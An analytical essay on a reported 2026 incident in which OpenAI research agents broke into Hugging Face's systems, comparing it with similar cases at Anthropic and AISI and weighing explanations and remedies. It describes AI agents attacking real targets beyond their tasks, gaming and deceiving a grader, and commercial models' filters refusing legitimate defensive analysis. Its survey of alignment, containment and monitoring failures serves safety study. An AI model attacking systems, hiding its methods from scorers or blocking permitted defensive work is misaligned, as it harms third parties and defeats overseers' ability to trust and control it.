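Mowshowitz calls the failure of alignment at OpenAI the one that "matters most". In his view, alignment has failed when an AI tries to hack what it should know is a real target, even if it doesn't succeed. He is almost as scathing about the sandboxes and the lack of supervision, and those failures support his argument. If two of the most careful AI companies can leave agents unsupervised for days, or connected to the internet by mistake, a safety plan has to work despite ordinary human incompetence. Such mistakes would be much less dangerous with a model that would not attack anyone even when it had the chance.

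However, the same incompetence affects training. OpenAI set its models faulty tasks and unintentionally scored them in a way that rewarded breaking into systems. A company that cannot keep its test environments in order may also struggle to keep errors out of its training.

Schneier draws the opposite lesson from the Hugging Face attack, that policy should turn to defence because so many other models could have done the same. Several security experts in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* agree about the threat and expect open-weight models to reproduce the attack within months. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, says organisations should know whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they can shut it down fast. Hugging Face spotted the agents only after they had spread through its systems, and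 the two organisations Anthropic reached could not spot the AI in theirs.

A third reading is that careless testing was to blame. Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had adopted increasingly aggressive training methods in its race with Anthropic. People had reportedly warned the company of a "breakaway hacking incident", and its staff were not surprised when one happened. The missed warnings of May and June fit this account well. But it does not explain why the agents attacked once careless testing had given them the opportunity.

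Some commentators answer that the agents had been told to hack and followed their instructions too zealously. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* attributes this view to Stamos and Woodward and argues against it. Its best guess is that the models were gaming the grader. The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues supports that guess. They found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and that most of the agents' schemes were attempts to fool the scorer. An agent that was simply too obedient would have had no reason to hide how it got its answer.

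Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, warned people who worry about misalignment not to claim too much. In a post quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he wrote that he suspected OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If so, the attack could not show that such training fails. The blog replied that he was only guessing.

OpenAI's later account makes the guess more plausible without confirming it. The company says that its research models often run without the safeguards, including "model training", that it uses for products. It had trained the main model to persist and to work with other agents, and it now promises to apply stricter alignment standards to experimental models as well. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part. Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the investigation with the same title, puts that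 model's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

The other cases are better evidence of whether alignment training works. Anthropic says that all three of its models had their safety training, and that it had removed only the filters and monitoring that guard against misuse. AISI's agents ran on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI also treats as models with alignment training. Shlegeris is right that the Hugging Face attack alone does not show that alignment training fails, but these cases show that the training leading companies used in mid-2026 did not reliably stop their models from attacking real targets.

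OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for its products, and found that the tendency to break into other systems can fall more than a hundredfold. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. Seven might still have been enough to break in, since a single agent found the exposed credentials and devised the first way into the servers, which hundreds of others then used. But with so few agents on the message board, they might never have found one another.

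Whether this counts as better alignment is also debatable. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, raises the concern that OpenAI is confusing treating the symptoms with reducing the misalignment itself. A model that behaves well only when given the right instructions is safe for customers who include them, but someone who stole the model would leave them out.

Later results do not show steady improvement. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked other people's software supply chains without permission more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models did. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, though those tests measure something different.

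### Who gets AI for defence

Safety filters on the leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, because the work meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines, so the analysis did not send any of the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before they need it. It adds that it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

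Mowshowitz thinks Hugging Face has itself to blame. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give approved defenders less restricted access, and Hugging Face had not joined either. He believes it stayed out for ideological reasons, because it champions open models, and then blamed the closed ones for refusing to help. As evidence, he quotes a Hugging Face employee who asked on social media why a money-losing platform should tie itself to one supplier when joining would take a long time and the models often refused even simple requests.

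Mowshowitz calls this a confession, but the reply also contains practical objections that many smaller organisations would share. An access programme helps only those who apply before an attack, and a clinic with no security staff is unlikely to apply. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after the break-in (OpenAI, 2026), which suggests it had no objection to Hugging Face as a member.

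Astral Codex Ten objects to the way Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, promoted the story. The Chinese model examined the records afterwards and did not identify the culprit, but Delangue shared posts saying it had made a "heroic stand" against OpenAI's model. Hugging Face benefits commercially when open models look good, so it has an interest in this version.

The blog's conclusion that nobody had defended anything goes too far, though. Hugging Face's AI-assisted system detected the intrusion, and its staff then expelled the attacker and replaced the stolen credentials. It is unclear how much this helped end the attack. OpenAI says Hugging Face stopped the activity, while Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, and that the attack then wound down.

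Better access to strong models during the attack would probably have changed little. The refusals delayed the investigation, but it still took only hours, and the agents had already been inside by then. Access beforehand could have mattered more, because Hugging Face might have used a strong model to find the two zero-days first. But it might also have missed them, as OpenAI had missed the flaws in its own internal service.

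This dispute is only about refusal safeguards. A company could relax those safeguards for defenders while training its models much harder not to break into computer systems.

### What would have prevented each attack

The table also includes a case in which attackers used open-weight agents to steal personnel records from an Asia-Pacific government. It separates two kinds of cyber defence because the organisation running an agent can contain it, but the target can only keep it out.

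| Case | Better alignment | Better containment by the tester | Better defence at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes, if nearly every agent had refused | Yes | Would have limited the attack, and might have prevented it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have stopped it once the model knew the target was real | Yes | Probably, since the techniques were basic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, if the model had acted on its first suspicion | Yes | Yes, if the scanner had isolated the package |
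| Anthropic's research model | Only if it had checked the target earlier | Yes | Probably |
| AISI's agents | Yes | Yes | The targets' caution did prevent the worst |
| Theft of personnel records | No, because the attackers chose the model | Does not apply | The only protection available |

In the first five cases, containment alone would have been enough. The testers controlled the machines and could have protected every target by disconnecting them from everything else, however badly the models behaved. In some cases this would have been easy. Anthropic only needed to check whether the internet was connected, and OpenAI could have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and kept it off until somebody understood what the agents were doing. AISI would have had to give up some realism, because its agents needed to download tools.

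Containment will be less useful outside tests. Customers want agents that can use the internet, log in to accounts and change files, so nobody can seal them off completely. An agent that is given an impossible task in an ordinary office may already have the access that OpenAI's agents had to work to get. Other people then depend on the agent's own restraint, whatever monitoring the customer has, and the defences of the systems the agent can reach.

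Those defences are hard to judge from the Hugging Face case. The company has since closed the flaws, narrowed its credentials and rebuilt its core systems. Mowshowitz compares this to whack-a-mole and doubts it would stop a similarly skilled attacker. A new flaw would still let an attacker in, but the attacker should reach much less, because credentials are narrower and, the company says, each cluster is now fully isolated. In the break-in, the agents went from one server to several clusters partly because a single compromised machine could obtain access to many others.

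The table also overrepresents accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could find their incidents by searching their own records, and they chose to publish them. Nobody can search the records of an open-weight model running on a criminal's computer. Attacks like the theft of the personnel records therefore become known only if the victim notices and reports them, and two of the three victims in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed the break-in.
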